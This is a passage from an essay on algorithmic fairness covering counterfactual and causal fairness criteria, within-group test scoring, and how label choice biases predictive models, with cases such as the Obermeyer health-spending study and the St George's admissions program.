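An employer who follows the corrected scores hires someone who will perform at 65 instead of 70. The correction does not make the prediction more accurate, because the uncorrected test already predicted performance perfectly. This differs from the case of the two SAT scores of 1,100, where a hard background might be a sign of greater promise.

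If training closes the whole gap, the first applicant performs at 75 and the employer gains 5 points instead of losing 5. Training that adds only 5 points would remove the loss. If closing the gap costs less than 5 points of performance are worth, the employer has a financial reason to hire the first applicant, whatever it thinks about injustice. The moral argument is needed only where training is unavailable, too expensive or not effective enough.

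Subtraction and ranking can also disagree. Suppose only the stronger students from underfunded schools apply, so their *U* runs from 60 to 100. The first applicant's corrected score is still 75, but now only 37.5% of the group score lower. Ranking would put the second applicant ahead, because it treats the two groups as equally able when here they are not.

### What the record would have been in another group

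The causal route leads to the same correction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Take a person from group *a* with the record *x*, and let *U* be the background factors that their group does not affect. Write *Ŷ*<sub>*g*</sub> for the prediction the model would make if this person belonged to group *g* and *U* stayed the same. The model is *counterfactually fair* if, for every possible prediction *y* and every other group *b*,

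$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}=y\mid x,a)=\Pr(\hat{Y}_{b}=y\mid x,a)$$

The left side is the chance that the model predicts *y* for a given person. The right side is the chance that it would have predicted *y* for the same person if they had belonged to *b* and everything that follows from group membership had changed.

The calculation for the applicant who scored 65 has three steps: inferring the background factor (75), changing the school, and working out the new score (also 75). A model that relies on *S* fails the test because it predicts 65 in the real case and 75 in the imagined one, while a model that relies on *U* passes because it predicts 75 in both. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is always counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that group membership does not influence.

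Removing race from the data does not achieve this. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer who ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group. If the insurer knows customers' race, it can work out how much of the preference for red comes from race and charge only for the part that signals aggressive driving.

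To meet the criterion, a lender must do more than predict accurately. Kusner and colleagues describe a prejudiced employer who turns away a qualified person. Without a job, that person may then default on a loan. The lender may not base its decision on default, even if it could foresee every one. It must predict from factors such as qualifications, which in their example do not depend on the person's group.

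Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex had influenced all three. One fair model estimated each student's underlying "knowledge". The other predicted earlier grades and test scores from race and sex alone, then used only each student's difference from that prediction. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with all the data and 0.894 for one without race and sex. It was 0.929 for the first fair model and 0.918 for the second, about 5–6% higher than with all the data. These errors measure the distance from recorded grades, which the researchers considered biased, so they don't show how well the models estimated students' real ability.

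The second fair model comes close to subtracting each group's average from its members' scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies a much simpler rule, *demographic parity*, which requires a model to select the same share of each group. Rosenblatt also argues that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies this rule counterfactually fair. On several data sets, two simple methods that kept the order of people within each group did better than three existing causal methods on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

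Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The test-score example supports Silva, because either condition can hold without the other. An employer who hired the best half of one group and the worst half of the other would satisfy demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness, since a strong applicant's chances would depend entirely on their group. If only stronger students from underfunded schools apply, as before, and the employer hires everyone with a corrected score above 80, the decision is counterfactually fair, but the employer hires 50% of applicants from underfunded schools and 25% of the others. Rosenblatt's claim is more reliable when the groups' background factors are alike, which is also when ranking and subtraction agree.

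### Blocking some causal paths and allowing others

Full counterfactual fairness removes every effect of group membership, including some that many people would accept. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied for graduate study. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments. If sex influenced the choice of department, admissions could not depend on that choice under full counterfactual fairness, even though the departments may have treated men and women alike.

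Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the user decide which effects to remove. A sceptical user starts by objecting to every causal path from group to decision unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which the group affects in a way the user considers acceptable. Choice of department might be one. A more trusting user starts by accepting every path except those that pass through a proxy, such as a name or an address.

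For simple linear models, the trusting version is a subtraction. Suppose a test score *X* depends on race *A*, on a proxy *P* and on other factors *N*:

$$X = \alpha A + \beta P + N$$

The corrected score is *X* − *βP*, which removes what the proxy added. If *P* is 1 for people from underfunded schools and 0 for others, and *β* is −10, this adds 10 points to the scores of the first group, as in the hiring example. Any effect of race that does not pass through the school remains in the score.

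The correction has to equal the effect of the school, which may differ from the gap in average scores between schools. If students at underfunded schools score 15 points lower on average, but 5 of those points come from discrimination they meet elsewhere, subtracting all 15 corrects for more than the school's effect. Ranking students within schools has the same problem. The sceptic's version also generally requires the model to use race as an input, so that it can remove only the objectionable effects of race.

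Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from statistics alone which case a model is in. They construct two causal scenarios that generate the same data on group, attributes, outcomes and predictions. In one, the group influences the best prediction only through an acceptable variable, and in the other it also does so through an objectionable path. To tell them apart, the user has to know or assume how the data came about. The user also has to judge which paths are morally acceptable.

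### A world in which race and sex have no effects

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose basing decisions on a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected traits such as race and sex have no effect on the outcome. The person stays in the same group in this world, whereas Kusner and colleagues imagine the person in another group and leave the effects of membership as they are.

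Nobody has data from such a world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it with a method much like Roemer's. If a non-white defendant's number of past offences is at the 5th percentile for non-white people of the same age, they replace it with the number at the 5th percentile for white people of that age. They adjust the training outcomes in a similar way, then use the altered data to train a model and make predictions.

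They applied the method to the COMPAS data as an illustration. Non-white defendants' predicted risk of reoffending fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, although it rose for 24% of them. For one 63-year-old man, the method reduced the number of past offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted risk fell from 83% to 30%. The method did not change the record of a 50-year-old white woman with 30 past offences, but her predicted risk fell from 94% to 53% because past offences predicted reoffending less strongly in the altered data. The 30% figure is of little use to a judge deciding whether to release the 63-year-old man, because it estimates his risk in a society he does not live in.

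Bothmann and colleagues say that removing indirect effects reflects what many anti-discrimination laws demand. US law demands less, because of the business necessity defence.

Fairness criteria do not conflict in the fictitious world. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, point out that groups in this world have equal base rates, which is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility results. A model can then have equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups, and fairness no longer reduces accuracy. They report that methods for approximating this world worked in simulations and on US mortgage data. They say that assuming equal base rates is justified if past discrimination and biased data collection account for the entire difference between the groups.

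The lender example meets that condition, but the lender still faces more defaults. In the fictitious world it would approve 800 high earners in group B. To approve as many in the real world, it has to add 400 of B's low earners, drawn by lot, to the 400 high earners. Of those 400 extra borrowers, 160 default, compared with 40 who would default in the fictitious world. The conflict with accuracy disappears only because Leininger and colleagues measure accuracy against repayments in the fictitious world.

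### Within-group scoring in the United States

American employment offices once ranked people within racial groups on a large scale. The US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery in the 1940s, and state offices used it to help decide which job seekers to refer to employers. In the early 1980s the Department of Labor encouraged the offices to use it for many more jobs and to refer the highest scorers first. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores, so ranking everyone together would have sharply reduced their referrals. Offices instead converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other) and compared the percentiles.

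In 1986 the Justice Department objected that adjusting test scores by race discriminated illegally against white applicants. The Labor Department agreed to have the National Research Council study the test. In 1989 the council's committee found that scores predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3, and supported continued adjustment. It based its argument on the test's weak predictive power rather than on past injustice. When a test is a weak predictor, groups can differ much more in their scores than in their work, and ranking all applicants together by unadjusted score turns away a larger share of capable Black workers than of capable white workers.

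Congress ended the practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

This history gives the view less support than it might seem to. The committee defended within-group scoring because the test was a poor measure, and an employer whose test measures performance exactly cannot make that argument. The ban does not mention schooling, so on its face it does not prevent an employer from adding 10 points to the score of an applicant who attended an underfunded school. But an American employer who used the methods of Kusner and colleagues or Bothmann and colleagues to correct test scores by race would violate the ban.

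### Effort that circumstances have shaped

Roemer's ranks account for the influence of circumstances on effort by attributing all differences between types to circumstances and all differences within a type to effort. The second assumption is doubtful, because the applicant who outscored 62.5% of people from underfunded schools may have worked harder, but may also have had more talent, a better teacher or a parent with time to help. Subtraction has the same weakness, since correcting the score to 75 removes the effect of only one unchosen cause.

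Narrower types would help up to a point. An employer could compare the applicant only with people from underfunded schools whose parents also helped them, and the applicant's rank might fall. But if enough circumstances are included, each type has only one member, leaving nobody to compare. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, lets the researcher decide which circumstances matter, so two employers who follow the method faithfully could choose different people.

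Philosophers also disagree about what people are responsible for. In their lecture slides *Inequality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy contrast the control view, which they attribute to G. A. Cohen and Roemer, with Ronald Dworkin and Marc Fleurbaey's view that people are responsible for their preferences. Suppose a woman takes a low-paid job because her upbringing led her to want it. If she is responsible for her preferences, the lender may count all of her low income against her. On the control view, the lender should discount the part of it that is typical of women raised as she was.

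Jorgensen's test is whether people had a real chance to avoid the factor. It is easier to apply here because nobody has to divide a person's achievements into effort and circumstance. But the test gives only a yes or no, so it cannot determine how many points to add to a score.

### Whether race and sex can be separated from their effects

Anyone who asks what a woman's record would have been if she had been a man has to decide which man to imagine. He might share her interests, or he might have the interests that boys usually acquire. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) point out in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that counterfactual fairness requires deciding which imagined worlds to compare and what makes one of them close to the real world.

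Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the problem is more basic. Causal models assume *modularity*, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. For example, a diagram of the Berkeley case has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. If modularity holds, removing the first arrow leaves "sex" with the same meaning and the same effect on admission.

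Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to show why an attribute cannot be separated from its supposed effects. Someone could draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Mass, accept the authority of the pope and believe in the resurrection, then remove these effects to study what being Catholic does by itself. But these beliefs and practices are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that sex and race work similarly. They therefore count being steered towards mathematics as part of being male, and think no "sex on its own" remains once its supposed effects are removed.

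Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters can put different names on identical job applications. This answers the claim that such causes make no sense. It is a weaker reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who accept that one can vary a trait for an individual but deny that this isolates the effect of the social category.

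The objection is much weaker when the correction concerns something that happened to a person. School funding is not part of what race means in the way that Mass is part of Catholicism. A state can raise a school's budget and observe what happens to test scores, so the 10 points in the hiring example have a clear meaning, even if they are hard to estimate. Kilbertus and colleagues focus on proxies partly for this reason. An employer can accept much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say and still correct for school funding or a documented period of wage discrimination. Removing the whole effect of being Black or a woman is harder to defend, and an employer who wants to do so may have to present the correction as a judgement about what people are owed instead of a measurement.

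### When everyone could do better

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, attack the causal criteria by asking what kinds of decisions they lead to. In their main example, a college can admit a fixed share of applicants and knows only their race and test score. The people with a stake in its policy all want more students to graduate, and value admitting students from an underrepresented group to different degrees. Someone's value for admitting an applicant with record *x* is

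$$u(x) = r(x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{applicant is in the underrepresented group}]$$

where *r*(*x*) is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, and *λ* is zero or more and varies from person to person. The theorem states that a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, or one of several related criteria, is almost always worse for all of these people than some other policy the college could adopt. The main assumptions are as follows.

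- The people with a stake agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on how to rank applicants within the same group. They disagree only about the balance between groups.
- Each group can include applicants worth admitting.
- The values that people place on applicants vary continuously, without large clusters at one value. For counterfactual fairness, this must hold for an applicant's actual value and the value they would have had in another group, taken together.
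- "Almost always" allows for exceptions, but they make up a negligible part of all the possible ways in which scores and outcomes could be distributed.

The proof relies on the fact that an efficient policy must set a cutoff for each group and admit the people above it. It must do so because everyone ranks the members of a group in the same way. The causal criteria also constrain how the cutoffs relate to one another, and cutoffs that meet all the constraints exist only by coincidence.

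In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Under this definition, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. For the applicants with the highest chance, the two can be equal only if all of those possible people have the highest chance too. If an applicant might have had any score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have the highest chance, and the same argument in reverse extends this to everyone in the applicant's own group. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

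Neither result applies to the hiring example. An underfunded school lowers every student's score by exactly 10 points, so a person's actual score determines the score they would have had otherwise. The theorem requires these two scores to vary separately, and the lottery result requires that anyone could have had any score. The employer can satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the cutoff 10 points lower for people from underfunded schools. Someone who values hiring a person from such a school as much as 10 points of performance would choose exactly those cutoffs, so no other policy is better for everyone. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that a constant shift is an exception to the lottery result, but they expect real effects to vary from person to person.

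Even when the effects vary from person to person, a rougher correction is possible. Suppose underfunded schools lowered the scores of half the students in a group by 20 points and did not affect the rest, and the employer adds back the average of 10 points for everyone in the group. This gives some people too much and others too little, so it does not satisfy counterfactual fairness exactly. But it still amounts to one cutoff for each group, which is the form an efficient policy takes. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to requiring exact counterfactual fairness, but a much weaker one to subtracting an average effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues would put the value of diversity directly into the college's objective, which also leads to a separate cutoff for each group. The two approaches differ mainly in whether the distance between the cutoffs is based on an estimate of past harm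 or on the value people place on diversity.

A defender of the exact criterion could also object to the list of people whose preferences count. It includes people who care about graduation and diversity, but leaves out applicants who would have a chance in the lottery and have none under the better policy. It also leaves out anyone who thinks applicants have a claim not to be judged on the effects of a bad school, even if that means fewer graduates. This objection does not help someone who holds Roemer's view, because a lottery ignores effort as well as circumstances. Roemer wanted to remove the effects of circumstances so that people would be held responsible for their effort.

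## Which outcome a model is trained to predict

A lender wants to know who will repay, and its records show which past borrowers did. Many other institutions cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they train a model on a different outcome that they can observe. The model learns to predict this outcome, called its label, regardless of why the developers chose it. Choosing another label can therefore resolve part, but not all, of the dispute about inherited disadvantage.

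The label is a recorded event, the target is the fact that event stands for, and the decision has a further aim. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares labels with targets in eight widely used tools. The table shows four of these tools and adds a plausible aim for each.

| Decision | Label | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to enrol in a care programme | Health spending | Illness | Help the patients who would benefit most |
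| Whom to release before trial | New arrest or missed court date | Crime or evading the court | Protect the public and hold trials without needless jail |
| Which families to investigate | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Child maltreatment | Keep children safe |
| Whom to hire | Sales, length of stay or client ratings | Job performance | Build a capable workforce |

Health spending may not accurately measure how sick patients are, and the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme would help most. Training the model to predict illness instead of spending can fix the first problem but not the second.

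### Health spending in place of illness

The clearest evidence on label choice concerns a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers use to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Companies usually keep the details secret, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the tool's inputs, scores and label, and to patients' medical records.

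The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

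The tool was well calibrated as a forecast of spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. The gap in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in death rates.

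The explanation was unequal spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poor patients may lack transport or time off work even when they have insurance, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Black patients also trust the health system less, which some studies trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

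The same spending figure can't be treated as an accurate measure of illness just because it accurately records money spent. Hellman's distinction between inaccurate data and accurate data about an unjust world therefore depends on what the institution uses the data to measure, and checking the files for mistakes can't show which kind the data are. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that spending would have passed a conventional validity test as a label because it is reliable and well measured.

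To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their labels. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. "Avoidable" spending means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
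|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected for the programmes. Even an insurer that cared only about money would have a reason to stop predicting total spending, because the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and the model trained on avoidable spending is the best at finding patients heading for one.

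The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to the possible effect of a new label.

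Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. This is a reason for caution about relying on human deliberation to make up for a crude model, as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do.

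The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then helped the manufacturer test a label that combined health with spending, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not add race to the model or impose a fairness constraint.

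They hoped to include the improvement in a later version. In 2023 Wang and colleagues identified the tool as Optum's ImpactPro and listed it as still in use and predicting costs. However, they took their description of what it predicts from the 2019 study, so their list is weak evidence about whether Optum had changed it. Such tools remain common. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an organisation that pays for health care reports using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management.

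Researchers have since developed routine checks on the choice of target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether a model's target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for choosing the least distorted of several available labels, and reports that it worked on the health-spending case with a sample of only 1,024 patients.

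A biased label also changes which attributes are worth using. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem with the same case. Suppose living far from a clinic lowers a patient's spending but not their need for care. Adding distance to the model would improve its forecasts of spending but make it worse at finding sick people.

### Arrests in place of crime

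Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so courts' risk tools usually predict arrests. According to FBI data for 2017, police cleared 46% of reported violent offences and 18% of reported property offences by arrest. Many crimes are never reported to the police.

Crimes that don't lead to an arrest would matter less if police were equally likely to catch offenders from every group. Suppose that 30% of released defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, and that police arrest 40% of these offenders in group A and 60% in group B. The rearrest rates are then 12% and 18%. A model that predicts rearrest correctly will rate members of B as one and a half times as risky on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking the model's predictions against rearrests would not reveal the error, as with the sexist managers' reviews.

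Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. Researchers who validate risk tools have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches victims' reports of their attackers' race.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested arrest as a measure of offending using police records from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Within each state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders more often for robbery and assault. This was largely because arrest rates were lower in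 places where a larger share of offenders were Black.

The label may therefore understate the risk posed by Black offenders relative to white offenders, which is the reverse of the problem with drug arrests. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and that Black communities may cooperate less with the police after a history of discrimination and over-policing. In either case, injustice makes the recorded figure too low, much as it does with health spending.

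Using only violent arrests removes many of the cases in which officers have the most discretion, but other errors remain. Arrest rates vary between places, and they vary so much between offences that the label can badly understate the risk of some offenders, such as sex offenders. The records leave out crimes that nobody reported, so researchers cannot use them alone to correct the label. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, even the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included.

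The match between arrests and victims' reports also suggests that biased policing does not fully explain the racial gap in arrests for violence. A perfect record of violent crime would probably still show a gap, and people would still have to decide what to do about its causes.

### Outcomes that depend on the institution

A label can record an event correctly and still mislead if the institution helped cause the event. Courts use missed court dates to judge who is likely to flee. In New York City, about 40% of people with a summons for a low-level offence, such as drinking in public, missed their court date in 2015, and the court issued a warrant for their arrest. The summons form gave the date near the bottom, below details such as the person's height and hair colour, and mentioned the warrant only on the back.

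Fishbane, Ouss and Shah helped the city redesign the form, with the date and place at the top and the warning about a warrant on the front. Police officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), the researchers compared people who received one of an officer's last old forms with people who received one of the same officer's first new ones. The share who missed court fell from 47% to 40.8%. Officers did not hand out the forms at random, but the two groups had similar records and offences.

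The second study was a randomised experiment with 23,243 people who had received the new form and given a phone number. Of those who got no text messages, 37.9% missed court, compared with 29.9% of those who got three in the week before their court date. Messages that mentioned the warrant worked better than messages that only helped people plan the trip. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the new form and the texts together prevented at least 30,000 warrants over three years. Most of the people who avoided a warrant lived in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with more Black and Hispanic residents, because police issue more summonses there.

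In a model trained on the old records, the whole 47% would have counted as a fact about defendants, although the form caused about one in eight of the missed dates. Three in ten people who got texts still missed court, so the results do not show that every absence is an accident. They also concern minor offences, for which courts do not usually jail people before the hearing. But they show that a court can change the outcome it is predicting, for much less than jail costs.

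In lending, too, a repayment forecast is correct only for the loan terms it assumed. The 67% interest that the lender would need to break even on low earners may itself push some of them into default. If repayment fell from 60% to 55%, the lender would need to charge 82%. Wang and colleagues point out that a medical model may learn that patients with asthma are at low risk when the real reason they do well is that hospitals send them to intensive care.

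Kleinberg, Obermeyer and others argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Their example was deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires a forecast of rain but no theory of how umbrellas affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that few decisions about people are like this. They looked for but did not find a case in which an institution could choose the best response without knowing what effects its responses would have.

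This is part of their broader case against what they call *predictive optimization*, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. They raise seven objections, including faulty labels, the gap between prediction and effect, and the difficulty of appealing. They conclude that all seven apply to all eight tools, though some of the evidence is partial or circumstantial. In their view, developers should have to justify such a tool before anyone uses it. They suggest simple eligibility rules instead, or lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

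The health-spending study counts partly against Wang and colleagues, because a new label removed most of the measured bias. The alternatives also involve guesses about effects. A judge who sets bail without a tool still has to estimate who will return to court, and may know no more about how jail affects the person than a judge who uses one. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their objection is strongest where an institution has never tried to change the outcome, as with New York's old form.

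### Choosing a label as a value judgement

Like Narayanan's two students, two equally ill patients may differ in how much they would gain from a care programme, so even a perfect measure of illness would not show whom the programme helps. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating the programme's effect on each person, and that health systems instead assume the neediest gain the most. A hospital could test this assumption by allocating some places by lottery and comparing the patients who got a place with those who did not.

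But training a model on benefit could reproduce the old disadvantage. Patients who lack transport or distrust doctors may gain less from a programme because they miss its appointments. A model that predicted benefit accurately would rank them lower, partly because of the same obstacles that had kept spending on their care low. The hospital could rank patients by need instead and accept a smaller total gain in health, or it could pay for transport and so change who benefits. More data would help predict the results of each choice, but the hospital would still have to decide how much weight to give a smaller gain for a sicker patient.

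Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that fairness need not reduce accuracy, contrary to a common claim, because the labels a model is trained to predict can differ from what its users want. A firm that wants good employees might train a hiring model to find applicants who resemble its current staff. A change that makes the model worse at finding similar applicants may make it better at finding good employees. Cofone concludes that there is no general conflict between fairness and accuracy, only a choice about which outcome to measure accuracy against.

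Training the hospital model to predict chronic conditions instead of total spending lowers the highest-scoring group's share of all spending from 16.5% to 12.1%, but raises its share of chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%. Whether this makes the model less accurate depends on whether the programme is meant for expensive patients or sick ones.

Cofone's second, weaker argument is that some definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, already include accuracy and so cannot conflict with it. But an institution can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about one group. When the lender did this by lottery, its share of correct decisions, measured against the outcome it cared about, fell from 70% to 63%.

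Changing the label also does not help when the original was already accurate, as the lender's repayment records were. If an employer stopped using supervisors' ratings, which reflect opinions as well as work, and measured performance accurately, Aliyah would still lack the skills her school never taught her. The lender can do more by changing the loan than by changing the label. If flexible instalments raised repayment among low earners from 60% to 75%, the gap in base rates between A and B would shrink from 12 points to 6, but low earners would still fall short of the lender's 80% threshold.

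An accurate label can also help the disadvantaged group. In the hospital's data, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2. To the extent that past injustice caused this difference, it is an inherited disadvantage, like the low incomes in group B. But a care programme gives more help to people who are sicker, so measuring illness accurately gets Black patients more help. The lender's accurate records, in contrast, lead it to refuse more people from B.

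## Predicting what will happen and predicting what people will accept

A lender can ask whether an applicant will repay and whether people would find it acceptable to refuse the applicant on a particular ground, such as low income. *Acceptability* means whether people judge a decision, or the use of an attribute, to be permissible. The acceptability of using an attribute can differ sharply from how well it predicts repayment. Having a parent in prison might predict default, but many people would object to refusing applicants for that reason. In a prejudiced town, a lender could turn away reliable applicants from an unpopular group and hear few complaints.

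The difference affects training because institutions often have many records of human judgements, such as past decisions or supervisors' ratings, but few records of outcomes. These judgements, like health spending, may be a poor label for what the institution wants to know.

### One loan file and three models

Suppose the lender from the earlier example receives the file of a low earner from group B. It has 100 past files with the same recorded facts, and three sets of labels for them. The lender once approved everyone as an experiment, so it knows that 60 of these applicants repaid. Loan officers had already recorded whom they would have approved, and they chose 30. Reviewers, who read one file each, judged that it would be acceptable to refuse the applicant because of low income in 45 cases.

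| Labels | What the model predicts | Score for the new file |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Whether the applicant will repay | 60% |
| Officers' decisions | Whether an officer would approve the loan | 30% |
| Reviewers' verdicts | Whether a reviewer would accept a refusal for low income | 45% |

Each score can be perfectly calibrated against its own labels, but different events would change each one. Smaller instalments might raise the first score, and a more generous head of lending would raise the second. The third might fall if reviewers learned that employers had rejected the applicant because of their group. The third score also depends on the ground for refusal, since someone who accepts a refusal for low income may object to one based on the applicant's postcode.

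The officers' labels are the hardest to interpret because each decision combines a forecast with a view about how much risk the bank should take. The officers may have thought that most of these applicants would default, or they may have expected 60% to repay and considered that too few. They may also have known something that is missing from the file, such as a promised job. If they would have approved 50 of 100 otherwise identical files from group A, a model that can infer an applicant's group will learn to favour A, even though both groups repay equally often.

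Combining the labels can hide the cost of lending. Suppose the lender marks a past file "approve" if the applicant repaid or if the reviewer objected to a refusal. Reviewers objected in 55% of cases. If they objected equally often for people who later defaulted, 22 of the 40 defaulters also get the label "approve", and the new file scores 82%, above the lender's 80% threshold. A manager who reads the score as a chance of repayment will expect 18 defaults in every 100 such loans and get 40. The reviewers may have been right that these people should get loans, but the score hides how much the loans will cost. Labels like these would lend some support to US officials' complaint that fairness rules force models to give untruthful answers.

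### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London in effect trained its selection program on human judgements before machine learning was common. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, studied how selectors chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to do the same, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he adjusted the program until its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' gradings in 1979. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

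The selectors had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The school judged the program by how often it agreed with the selectors, so the bias raised its measured accuracy.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in November 1986 when he saw an administrator using the program. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), he recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score changed from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants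 a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

The program could keep excluding applicants without anyone disliking them. A senior committee had reviewed it and seen nothing wrong, and Collier says that when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep quiet. St George's also had a higher share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools, about 12% compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. A program that copied the selectors at another school might therefore have been worse.

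The program made the discrimination easier to prove. Selectors can always say they rejected someone for another reason, but Collier could alter two entries and see the score change. An institution can model its own past decisions to find out how its staff have been making them, without using the model to make new ones.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Labels can also differ depending on what people are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of training a model to detect rule violations. Developers can ask people whether certain facts are present and then apply the rule by computer, or ask people directly whether someone has broken the rule. If the rule depends only on those facts, one would expect the same result from both methods.

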